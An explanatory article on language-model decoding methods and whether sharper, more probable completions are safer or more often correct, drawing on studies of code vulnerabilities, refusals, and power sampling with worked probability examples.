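# Does the most likely completion tend to be the safer one?

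## How a language model chooses a completion

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text that comes back is the completion. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses the probabilities to produce the completion. Anyone who deploys a model has to choose its decoding settings, some of which keep the completion close to the most probable text while others allow more randomness. The question here is whether staying close to the most probable text also makes completions safer, meaning fewer security flaws in code, less toxic or harmful content, and fewer false statements.

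Many people expect the most likely completion to be the safer one. Zenn and Geiping (2026), who compared probability with correctness under eight decoding methods in *When are likely answers right?*, grant that this expectation is natural but call it "too simple". It rests on the fact that models learn their probabilities from enormous collections of human writing, most of which is sound. Most sentences about the capital of France, for example, name Paris. On this reasoning, if errors are a minority in the training text, they should also be a minority in the model's probabilities, and a procedure that drops improbable text should drop errors too.

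Practical advice also tends to associate low temperature with accuracy. Mistral AI, in its guide *Temperature*, associates low values with "focusing on accuracy". Cohere, in a guide also titled *Temperature*, recommends low values for tasks that have a "correct" answer and warns that output is less grounded at high values. According to a University of New Mexico teaching page, the advice to use low values for facts and code and high values for creative work is everywhere in the documentation. One contributor to an OpenAI forum thread, *Temperature docs for 1 max vs 2 max*, went further and argued for a ceiling of 1.0, partly on the grounds that models lose the ability to censor themselves above it. That claim is a user's impression rather than a measurement, but it states the popular belief plainly.

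A language model's probabilities estimate how often a passage would turn up in the kind of text the model learned from, so high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ (2026) puts it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Nothing in the training objective refers to whether a statement is true or a program is secure. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, found that about 40% of the programs they obtained from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. They pointed out that the most likely completion is the one that best fits the code before it, which isn't necessarily the best code.

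### From tokens to sequence probability

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given the prompt and any text that already follows it, the model computes a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Decoding picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until decoding picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

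The probability of a whole completion follows by multiplication. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ for the m tokens of the completion y. Its sequence probability is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A completion's sequence probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so it tends to shrink as the text grows. A completion of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. For this completion it is about −10.5. On either measure, a long text can score lower than a short one even if the model gave every token a high probability.

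A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers make a post-trained model by training a base model further, often by rewarding responses that people prefer, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. The post-trained model still assigns a probability to every completion, but the further training changes those probabilities, so a refusal that was improbable under the base model may now be the most probable reply.

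### Choosing one token at a time

Greedy decoding takes the next-token probabilities and returns the token at the top, at every step. Chance plays no part.

The opposite approach, pure sampling, draws each token at random with the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.3 comes up in 30% of draws, and whole completions come up as often as their sequence probabilities imply. The weakness is that even a small chance of drawing an implausible token at each step adds up over a long completion. Aboulalaâ supposes that such tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one is then practically 1, and everything after that token builds on it. Most of the other settings are meant to make implausible tokens less likely to be drawn.

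Temperature does so by rescaling. It takes the logits and a number T, and divides every logit by T before the softmax. If z(v) is the logit of token v, the new probability is

p_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1 again. What comes out is a new set of next-token probabilities, from which the procedure draws one token. Suppose that the prompt is "The sun is shining and the sky is" and that only three tokens are possible:

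| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| clear | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| grey | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Halving the temperature cuts "grey" from one draw in ten to about one in 46, and doubling it makes "grey" almost twice as common. The order of the tokens never changes, and no token's probability drops to zero while T is above 0. The sentence comes from NYU's guide *Effect of Temperature*, which pairs it with Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash. At a temperature of 2.0, the possible endings include "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today" as well as the usual blue, while at 0.1 blue is probably the only one.

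As the temperature T approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, so "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding. Cohere promises the same output every time at that setting, but according to Real Python's glossary entry *temperature*, even 0.0 does not make results fully deterministic in practice.

Truncation keeps a set of the most probable next tokens, sets the probabilities of all others to zero and divides the kept probabilities by their sum. The rationale in the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* is that high-probability words "are probably good continuations", which is the popular expectation applied to single words. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 2 in the example at T = 1, only "blue" and "clear" remain, with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add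 up to at least a threshold p, so the number kept varies from step to step.

Top-k and top-p sampling behave differently when some positions in a text are far more predictable than others. In an example from Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), keeping the six most likely words (k = 6) after "The" covers only about two-thirds of the probability and excludes reasonable nouns such as "people" and "house". After "The car", the same k covers nearly all the probability and includes words that don't fit. Top-p with p = 0.92 keeps nine words after "The" and three after "The car".

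### How greedy decoding misses the mode

All of these methods choose one token at a time. The mode is the completion with the highest sequence probability, which depends on the whole text, so choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce it.

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely completion, as an example with two-token completions shows. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, at 0.1 each. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a completion of probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The most likely completion starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, six times as high. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Beyond Tokens* that greedy search overlooks high-probability words that become available only after a lower-probability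 one.

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable completion rarer in this example. At T = 0.5, the probability of starting with B falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and the probability of drawing the most probable completion falls from 0.36 to 0.30. This happens even though the probabilities for the first token and for the tokens after B become sharper (the ten equal probabilities after A don't change). Power sampling instead sharpens the distribution over whole completions, by raising each completion's probability to a power α and rescaling. With α = 2, the counterpart of T = 0.5, the probability of the most probable completion rises from 0.36 to 0.78. Zenn and Geiping prove that in general no single token-level temperature reproduces this sequence-level distribution. "Sharper," like "most likely," can therefore refer to single tokens or to whole completions, so a finding about temperature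 does not necessarily apply to sequence probability.

Beam search is the classic way to get closer to the mode. At every step it extends each of its K partial completions, called beams, by every possible token, scores the results by sequence probability and keeps the best K. It returns the highest-scoring finished completion. With one beam, this is greedy decoding. Two beams are enough to find the mode in the example above, since both A and B survive the first step. In general, beam search only approximates the mode, because certainty would require a K so large that the search never discards anything, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens, by Aboulalaâ's count. Beam search also tends to give short or repetitive text in open-ended writing, and Aboulalaâ reports that it had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026.

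Other methods work on finished completions. Reranking orders a list of completions by a score and shows the top one. Best-of-n also generates the list. It uses a chosen sampling method to generate n completions of a prompt, then returns the one with the highest score. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) defines best-of-n for any scoring function, so the name alone doesn't specify what kind of completion the method favors. If the score is sequence probability, best-of-n searches for the most probable completion. If the score comes from a toxicity classifier, or from a second model trained to predict whether an answer is correct, best-of-n may well return a completion that is less probable under the language model than the others.

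### Three meanings of "most likely"

People use "the most likely completion" to mean the greedy output, the mode, or the top-ranked of several samples. In the two-token example, the greedy output has probability 0.06 and the mode 0.36. Ranking ten samples at T = 1 by sequence probability finds the mode in about 99% of cases. Ranked sampling stops finding the mode in longer text. If the mode has a probability of 1 in 38,000, for example, ten samples will almost never include it, and the top-ranked sample is only the most probable of those ten.

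Pearce and colleagues wrote of the most likely completion in general terms, but in 2021 Copilot showed its users a ranked list. The researchers requested up to 25 options for each prompt and left the temperature at its default, which GitHub had not disclosed. Copilot gave each option a confidence score labelled "mean prob." and offered the highest-scoring one as the default. One of Copilot's maintainers described the score as an aggregate of the probabilities of all the tokens. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service REST API reference* documents a similar parameter for developers, best_of, which generates several completions and returns the one with the highest log-probability per token.

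Ranking completions by average log-probability per token can give a different order from ranking them by sequence probability. Suppose one completion has 5 tokens and a log-probability of −3, and another has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −8. The short one has a much higher sequence probability, but the long one has the higher average per token, at −0.4 against −0.6. Many beam search programs make a similar adjustment for length, so two systems that both rank by probability can put different texts at the top.

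### What "safe" means

To say that one decoding setting is safer than another, we need a safety property that can be judged for each completion. Usually the property is that code contains no known weakness, that text contains no toxic or harmful content, or that text makes no false claim. The judge may be a person or a checker, which is an automatic test such as a source code scanner, a unit test or a toxicity classifier.

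Pearce and colleagues show how narrowly such a property must be defined before anyone can count it. They wrote each prompt so that a naive completion could contain one particular weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. They checked only for that weakness, using the code scanner CodeQL where they could and reading the code themselves where they could not. They counted a completion as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness. They did not check whether an attacker could exploit the weakness or whether the program did what it was supposed to do.

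One of their examples is a short C program for a shopping list, which prompts the user for the number of items and reserves memory for that many. It works for an ordinary shopper, but it never checks the number, so a user can request far too much memory, or type −1 and make the value wrap around. The program is unsafe by the property in question however well it runs, and a program that does nothing useful can pass as safe.

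For text with some desired property, Welleck and colleagues write the target as p(y | x) × c(y), where p is the model's probability for completion y given prompt x, and c is a criterion that can give low values to toxic text or buggy code. Greedy decoding, temperature, truncation and beam search use only p, so they favour safe text only to the extent that p already does for that prompt.

The unsafe rate is the share of completions that violate the stated property under a stated decoding setting, and it is the quantity to compare between settings. It depends on the model and the prompts as well as the setting. Greedy decoding gives the same completion every time for a given prompt, apart from the small irregularities already mentioned, so the unsafe rate for that prompt is either 0 or 1. Under sampling, the rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

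## When sharper decoding lowers the share of unsafe outputs

Sharpening lowers the unsafe rate for a prompt when the unsafe completions tend to be the less probable ones, and raises it when they tend to be the more probable ones. For sharpening over whole completions this rule is exact, and the proof takes only a few lines. It concerns the power distribution, from which the power sampling described earlier draws its completions. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used it to get better answers to mathematics and coding problems out of language models without further training. In symbols, it gives a completion s the probability

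p_α(s) = p(s)^α / Z(α), with Z(α) = Σ p(s)^α

where p(s) is the model's sequence probability for a fixed prompt and the sum runs over all possible completions. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling. If one completion is twice as probable as another, it becomes four times as probable at α = 2 and 16 times at α = 4. As α grows without limit, the mode takes all the probability.

### The covariance identity

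Let f(s) be a number that describes a completion, such as 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, or a classifier's toxicity score. Write E_α for an average under the power distribution. To see how E_α[f] responds to more sharpening, start from the logarithm:

log p_α(s) = α log p(s) − log Z(α)

The derivative of log Z(α) with respect to α is Σ p(s)^α log p(s) / Z(α), which is the same thing as E_α[log p]. Differentiating the line above therefore gives

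d p_α(s) / dα = p_α(s) × (log p(s) − E_α[log p])

So a completion gains probability while its log-probability is above the current average, and loses probability while it is below. Multiplying both sides by f(s) and summing over all completions gives

d E_α[f] / dα = E_α[f × log p] − E_α[f] × E_α[log p] = Cov_α(f, log p)

The result is the covariance of f with the log-probability, which is positive if f tends to increase with log p and negative if it tends to decrease. Zenn and Geiping state this identity in their study of probability and correctness. A month earlier, Tomihari and Sato (2026) showed in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that a similar covariance governs how much sharpening improves a model's answers. The step involving Z is much older. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that variants of it are standard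 in statistical physics.

If f is 1 for unsafe completions and 0 for safe ones, its average is the unsafe rate, U. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, work out the yes-or-no case for correct and incorrect answers. Applied to unsafe and safe completions, their formula becomes

dU / dα = U × (1 − U) × (mean log p of unsafe completions − mean log p of safe completions)

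with both means taken under p_α. Sharpening a little more lowers the unsafe rate exactly when the difference in brackets is negative. The factor U × (1 − U) is largest at an unsafe rate of 50% and shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0 or 100%, where there is little left to change.

The derivation works for any property of a completion, so the identity can't show whether sharpening is safe or dangerous in general. The effect depends on which completions of a given prompt are the probable ones, and this can be measured. For correctness, Zenn and Geiping found that correlations with probability within single prompts centre on zero, so we can't assume that the correlation for a given prompt is positive or negative.

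### Two prompts that move in opposite directions

Suppose prompt A has three possible completions, a safe one with probability 0.5 and two unsafe ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Prompt B has an unsafe completion at 0.4 and two safe ones at 0.35 and 0.25. At α = 2, the weights for prompt A are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the unsafe rate is 0.13 / 0.38, or 34%. The other entries follow in the same way:

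| Unsafe rate | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 50% | 34% | 13% | 0% |
| Prompt B | 40% | 46% | 58% | 100% |
| Average of both | 45% | 40% | 35% | 50% |

The total probability of safe text is a poor guide to whether the mode is safe. Prompt B starts out as the safer of the two prompts, with 60% of its probability on safe completions, but its mode is unsafe because the safe probability is split between two texts and the unsafe probability is all on one. Sharpening therefore makes its outputs less safe. The reverse can also happen. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, point out that a model can give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still usually return a wrong one, because the wrong answers together hold more probability. Sharpening helps in that case.

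The average in the bottom row is also misleading because it hides that prompt B gets worse at every step. A tester who compared the averages at α = 1 and α = 2 would conclude that sharpening makes the system safer, while one who compared α = 1 with the mode would conclude the opposite. Mattei and Loureiro similarly warn that lowering a classifier's temperature makes every prediction more concentrated but can have unexpected effects on the overall proportions of the classes.

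Real prompts respond differently to the same amount of sharpening, at least in correctness. Xiao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 competition mathematics problems from MATH500, using five values of α between 1 and 16. One problem reached its best accuracy only at α = 16, while another was already at 100% at α = 2. The best single setting for all 20 was α = 2, but accuracy there was 13 percentage points lower than with the best α for each problem. Some of that gap is probably noise, since picking the highest of five noisy estimates for each problem overstates the accuracy that choosing α separately would achieve.

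The effect of sharpening can also reverse for a single prompt as α increases. Xiao and colleagues show that as α goes to infinity, the difference in mean log-probability between safe and unsafe completions approaches the difference between the most probable completion of each kind, whatever its sign was at α = 1. Suppose a prompt has one unsafe completion with probability 0.3, two safe ones at 0.25 each, and twenty more unsafe ones at 0.01 each. Its unsafe rate is 50% at α = 1. At α = 2 the rate falls to 42%, because the twenty improbable completions lose nearly all their probability. By α = 4 it is back at 51%, and at the mode it is 100%, because the most probable completion is unsafe.

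Greedy decoding gives each prompt a single output, so each prompt's unsafe rate is 0 or 1, and a test on many prompts counts those whose output is unsafe. If greedy decoding finds the mode on both example prompts, the test records one failure in two. It doesn't show that half of the samples from prompt A would have been unsafe, or that most of the samples from prompt B would have been safe.

### Why temperature follows the identity only roughly

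No one can sample exactly from the power distribution for any but very short text, because Z(α) is a sum over every possible completion. Available samplers approximate it, and Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that they do so poorly. One popular type grows 64 partial completions in parallel, discarding those with low weight and duplicating those with high weight. At α = 4, about eight of the 64 carried nearly all the weight within 64 tokens of each round of duplication. Talwar and colleagues conclude that such samplers in effect search for high-probability text and respond little to α. On a prompt like B, that would put the unsafe rate closer to 100% than the formula predicts for the stated α.

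Most deployed systems instead apply temperature token by token, with 1/T in the role of α. Zenn and Geiping show that sampling at temperature T gives a completion of m tokens the probability

p(s)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ)

where each Z is the sum of the next-token probabilities at that position, each raised to the power α. The numerator is the same as in the power distribution. The denominator is different, because it depends on the path the completion takes. Where the model is nearly certain of the next token, Z is close to 1. Where ten tokens are equally likely, Z is 0.1 at α = 2, and dividing by 0.1 makes the completion ten times as probable. Compared with the power distribution, temperature therefore favours completions that pass through uncertain stretches.

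In the two-token example from the previous section, the likelier first token, A, leads to ten equally likely continuations, while B leads mostly to one. Suppose all completions starting with A are unsafe and all those starting with B are safe. The unsafe rate is then 60% under ordinary sampling. Sampling from the power distribution at α = 2 lowers it to 22%, but sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 69%. With further sharpening, the power distribution concentrates on the mode, which is safe, while low-temperature sampling approaches the greedy output, which is unsafe.

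Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the discrepancy for any two candidate tokens. It depends on the Rényi entropy of what follows each token, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the possible continuations. The more varied a token's continuations, the more the power distribution lowers that token's probability relative to temperature sampling. In the example, this correction multiplies the odds of starting with A by 0.12, from 2.25 at temperature 0.5 to 0.27 under the power distribution. Karan and Du describe the same effect, saying that the power distribution favours tokens with a few probable continuations, while low temperature favours tokens with many improbable ones.

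Temperature has its own covariance identity, which replaces log p(s) with a sum over positions. Each term is the log-probability of the chosen token minus the average log-probability at that position. The sum is higher for a completion that takes the likelier option at each step, however uncertain the step was to begin with. Temperature and the power distribution are identical for single-token completions, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and whenever the denominators multiply to the same number along every path. Otherwise, a lower temperature may not even make the output as a whole less varied. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which lowering the temperature over a certain range increases the entropy of the complete text.

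The two methods also give different results in practice. Xiao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Math-7B with ordinary sampling, low temperature and an approximate power sampler. On MATH500, low temperature barely changed accuracy (36.2% to 36.6%), while power sampling raised it to 42.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, low temperature raised accuracy from 33.3% to 43.0%, while power sampling reached only 34.5%. These tests measured correctness rather than safety, and with only 198 questions, some of the difference on GPQA Diamond could be due to chance. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that both methods have the same effect.

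### The effect of length

Sequence probability also depends on a completion's length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a sequence probability of 0.35, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.97 each have one of only 0.05, even though each token is more probable. The short completion is about seven times as probable as the long one. At α = 2, that factor grows to more than 50.

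*REFA* (2024) proposes a training method that has to guard against models making their preferred responses more probable simply by making them short. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found the same bias towards short completions while building a sampler for the power distribution. A partial completion in their sampler loses weight with every token, so one that stops early keeps its weight while the others continue to lose theirs. In a test where the candidates should otherwise have had equal weights, the weighted average length was 25.9 tokens below the unweighted average, and they had to add a correction.

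Ranking by average log-probability per token reverses the order of the two texts above, since 0.97 is higher than 0.9. It may also favour long responses, which tend to get better averages because more of their tokens come late in the text. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that tokens near the end of a response have higher log-probabilities than those near the beginning, because the model becomes more confident as the text goes on.

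The choice of ranking matters for safety because refusals are often short. If the ten-token text is a refusal and the hundred-token text gives harmful instructions, sequence probability ranks the refusal first, while the per-token average ranks the instructions first. Length also affects how refusals are measured. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) scores how readily a model produces stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and its counterparts in other languages. Total probability favours shorter phrases, so the study also divides each log-probability by the number of tokens to make languages comparable.

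Refusals are formulaic as well as short. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the opening "I can't" accounted for about 88% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusals in a test with 11,000 prompts. A harmful answer can take many more forms. Suppose a model gives one stock refusal a probability of 5% and spreads the other 95% evenly over 950 wordings of a harmful answer. The refusal is then the most likely completion. Raising each completion's probability to the power α and renormalizing lowers the unsafe rate from 95% at α = 1 to 28% at α = 2. Lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately, raises the unsafe rate if all the harmful answers open with the same token and the refusal opens with a different one. The rate is 99.7% at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding returns a harmful answer every time.

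The shorter completion is sometimes the unsafe one. The shopping-list program described earlier was unsafe because it never checked the number the user typed. Adding the check takes extra tokens, each of which multiplies the sequence probability by at most 1. Other things being equal, the program without the check is therefore more probable.

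## Whether more probable answers are more often correct

Correct answers are easier to count than safe ones, because a program can compare the end of a completion with a known solution. Zenn and Geiping ran the broadest test of whether probable answers tend to be right. They used 14 models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, half base models and half post-trained. Their six benchmarks cover competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), three school and university subjects (MMLU), medical exams (MedQA), short Python programs (HumanEval) and instruction following (IFEval), with at most 500 prompts from each.

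Zenn and Geiping used eight decoding methods. Four act on one token at a time: low temperature, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling, which drops every token below a fixed probability. Beam search and best-of-n, scored by sequence probability, are ways to search for the mode, the single most probable sequence. The other two approximate the power distribution. Zenn and Geiping then checked whether probability correlates with correctness across the questions in a benchmark, across the settings of one method, across methods, and across repeated answers to a single question.

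### Across questions, settings and methods

Qwen3-8B-Base's answers to MATH500 were sorted by log-probability into ten equal groups. Each group's average log-probability had a nearly perfect positive correlation with its share of correct answers. The correlation was weaker but still positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. It was negative on IFEval, which tests whether a completion obeys explicit instructions, so the more probable completions failed more often there.

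These correlations depended on the benchmark and the model, but hardly on which decoding method produced the answers. Post-trained models showed mostly positive correlations, including small ones on IFEval, while base models varied more. Grouping makes the link look tighter than it is, because averaging hides the scatter within each group. Rank correlations on individual answers showed the same pattern but were less extreme.

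Anyone choosing a decoding setting needs to know whether a setting that produces more probable answers also produces more correct ones. Zenn and Geiping tested this by comparing the extreme settings of each method, such as n = 8 and n = 32 for best-of-n. Changing the setting almost always changed the probability of the answers, but the more probable answers were less accurate about as often as they were more accurate. No method behaved consistently across models and benchmarks.

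Switching methods was no more dependable. The baseline was a temperature of 0.25, and no competing method reliably beat it across benchmarks, even though each got its best setting, chosen after the results were known. The two power samplers found more probable answers, and on MATH500 these were often more accurate too, but this pattern did not hold elsewhere. Token-level methods often gave answers that were less probable and more accurate than the baseline's. Beam search did poorly, but the version tested adjusts for length and wrote very long answers, so its scores are weak evidence about the mode.

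### Among answers to the same question

Decoding chooses among possible answers to one question, so the most relevant test compares answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness. The correlations were distributed symmetrically around zero for both base and post-trained models. The average correlation was positive only on MATH500.

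Some of that spread must be noise, because with 32 answers a correlation of 0.2 in either direction can easily arise by chance. The average over hundreds of questions is more reliable. Outside MATH500, knowing which of two answers was more probable gave almost no information, on average, about which was right. However, the model rarely produces its least probable answers at a temperature of 0.25, so the result doesn't rule out that those are worse than the rest.

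The link between probability and correctness was stronger where the model was more accurate. Questions with a larger share of correct answers tended to have more positive correlations, though with a lot of overlap. The correlation across questions also rose with accuracy. Over all benchmarks, methods and models, that correlation and accuracy were themselves correlated at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. A plausible reason is that a model's errors are departures from its usual answer when it mostly gets a question right, but are the usual answer itself when it mostly gets the question wrong.

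Self-consistency samples several answers to a question and returns the most common final result. If more probable answers were more often correct, giving their votes more weight should help. For low-temperature samples from the Qwen3 models, however, plain majority voting mostly beat probability-weighted voting.

These results may not generalize, because the models are small and Zenn and Geiping capped completions at 3,072 tokens, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. When they switched it on for Qwen3, many completions hit the cap before reaching an answer, so that experiment can't show whether long reasoning changes the relationship.

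Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) later allowed much longer answers in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They drew eight completions per problem, each up to 16,384 tokens long, from three newer models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, then weighted each completion as the power distribution with α = 4 would. This did worse than equal weighting in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for Nemotron-4B on the mathematics benchmark LiveAoPSBench, from 34.1% to 15.7%.

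Their table also contains some support for probability. Compared with simply taking the first completion, the weighted choice was better in seven of the nine combinations, by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points, and worse in the other two. Probability therefore carried some information about correctness in most of these tests, but less than the number of completions that agreed. (In the case of Nemotron-4B on LiveAoPSBench, the first completion was right 21.5% of the time, so following probability was worse than ignoring it.)

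Yang and colleagues explain how sharpening can make single answers more accurate but majority votes less accurate. In one representative setting, it raised the average probability of a correct answer from 43.3% to 46.4%, but raised that of the most probable wrong answer even more. On average, the correct answer went from 13 percentage points ahead of the most probable wrong answer to 7 points behind it.

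### Easy questions and right answers

Probability can show which questions are easy without showing which answer to a given question is right. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and gets it right twice. Every answer to the easy question has a log-probability of −10 and every answer to the hard one has a log-probability of −40, whether right or wrong. If we pool the 20 answers, the more probable half is 90% correct and the less probable half is 20% correct. But all ten answers to each question are equally probable, so probability doesn't help in choosing among them.

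The covariance between correctness and log-probability splits into two parts in the same way:

total covariance = covariance of the question averages + average covariance within questions

In the example, the covariance of the averages is 0.35 × 15 = 5.25 and the covariance within questions is 0. The covariance identity in the previous section implies that sharpening can only use the covariance within questions, because decoding can't replace a hard question with an easy one. This explains how Zenn and Geiping could find strong correlations across a benchmark but almost no dependable benefit from raising probability.

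The rank correlations barely changed when Zenn and Geiping repeated the comparison across questions with the average log-probability per token. This suggests that the correlations don't arise just because hard problems lead to longer answers, which have lower sequence probabilities.

### The case for power sampling

The strongest evidence that probable answers are better comes from work on power sampling. *Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) states the premise of this work, which is that among continuations of a fixed prompt, those to which the base model assigns higher probability tend to be correct more often. Zenn and Geiping found this relationship on MATH500 but not in general.

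The sampler that Karan and Du built writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each new block, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on at low temperature, and either accepts the new version or keeps the old one. The probability of accepting is 1 or the following ratio, whichever is smaller:

[p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]

Here q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. The first factor in each product favours the more probable text, and the second corrects for the rewriting step proposing some versions more often than others. With enough repetitions, the method samples from the power distribution. Karan and Du used α = 4 and ten repetitions per block, so they generated nearly nine times as many tokens as usual.

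Sampling alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8% on MATH500, from 32.9% to 57.3% on HumanEval and from 27.8% to 38.9% on GPQA. Karan and Du also tested a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems. It scored slightly higher on MATH500 (78.5%) and GPQA (39.9%) but lower on HumanEval (53.7%).

Most of the gain in mathematics did not require power sampling, however. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 was enough to reach 69.0% on MATH500, which accounts for 19 of the 25 percentage points. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, found a similar split on other models. Their method is the one with 64 parallel completions described in the previous section, and it takes much less time than Karan and Du's. These are their accuracies on MATH500:

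| Model | T = 1 | T = 0.25 | Karan and Du's sampler | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The large jump between the first two columns for the Qwen2.5 models fits the blind spot in Zenn and Geiping's test. Ordinary sampling from these models produces many poor answers. A low temperature removes them, and after that, raising the probability further helps less. Qwen3-4B, which already does well at T = 1, gains only 4 points in all.

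The gains in programming are less certain. Karan and Du report that switching from ordinary sampling to power sampling raises Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval score from 32.9% to 62.2%, while Azizi and colleagues report a rise from 64.0% to 76.2%. The ordinary-sampling score is nearly twice as high in the second paper, probably because of a difference in prompting or in how the test extracts the program. Qwen3-4B's HumanEval score fell from 46.8% to 40.8% at low temperature. Azizi and colleagues suggest that sharpening from the first token cuts short the reasoning this model is trained to write out. Their sampler, which increases α gradually over the first 100 tokens, reached 50.6%.

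*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampler that tries several continuations and estimates how probable the resulting text is before choosing one. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in any of these experiments, it raised accuracy from 57.7% to 74.8% on MATH500 and from 37.6% to 42.9% on GPQA. Low temperature gave 68.2% and 41.4%, respectively. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been through reinforcement learning, power sampling raised MATH500 accuracy by one percentage point, while low temperature reduced it from 49.2% to 41.2%.

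More sharpening does not always help, even in these favourable tests. Ji and colleagues got their best results with α at 4 or 5, and worse results at 8. Karan and Du found little change in accuracy above α = 2, and they note that maximising likelihood directly is not necessarily the best way to reason.

Practical samplers only approximate the power distribution, so Talwar and colleagues tried to fine-tune models to give each completion the probability it would have under that distribution with α = 4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct improved little over low-temperature sampling on MATH500 and not at all on GPQA. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended up producing very short completions, an extreme case of the length bias described earlier. Talwar and colleagues conclude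 that sharpening helps when the model already suits the task, which agrees with Zenn and Geiping's finding about accuracy.

They also tested a much cruder procedure on the base model, which generates 16 completions at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. It scored 70.0% on MATH500, almost the same as the 70.6% they measured for Power-SMC. So the benefit on MATH500 seems to come from favouring probable text, which fits the premise, but it doesn't depend on sampling accurately from the power distribution.

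Karan and Du's sampler has helped less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran it with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It raised the accuracy of three base models on MATH500 by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points. These gains are smaller than Karan and Du's partly because the baseline used a temperature of 0.6 rather than 1. The sampler gave no consistent gain on problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics competition. For example, Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 20.0% to 16.7% on the 2024 problems. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% with standard sampling to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition roughly doubled.

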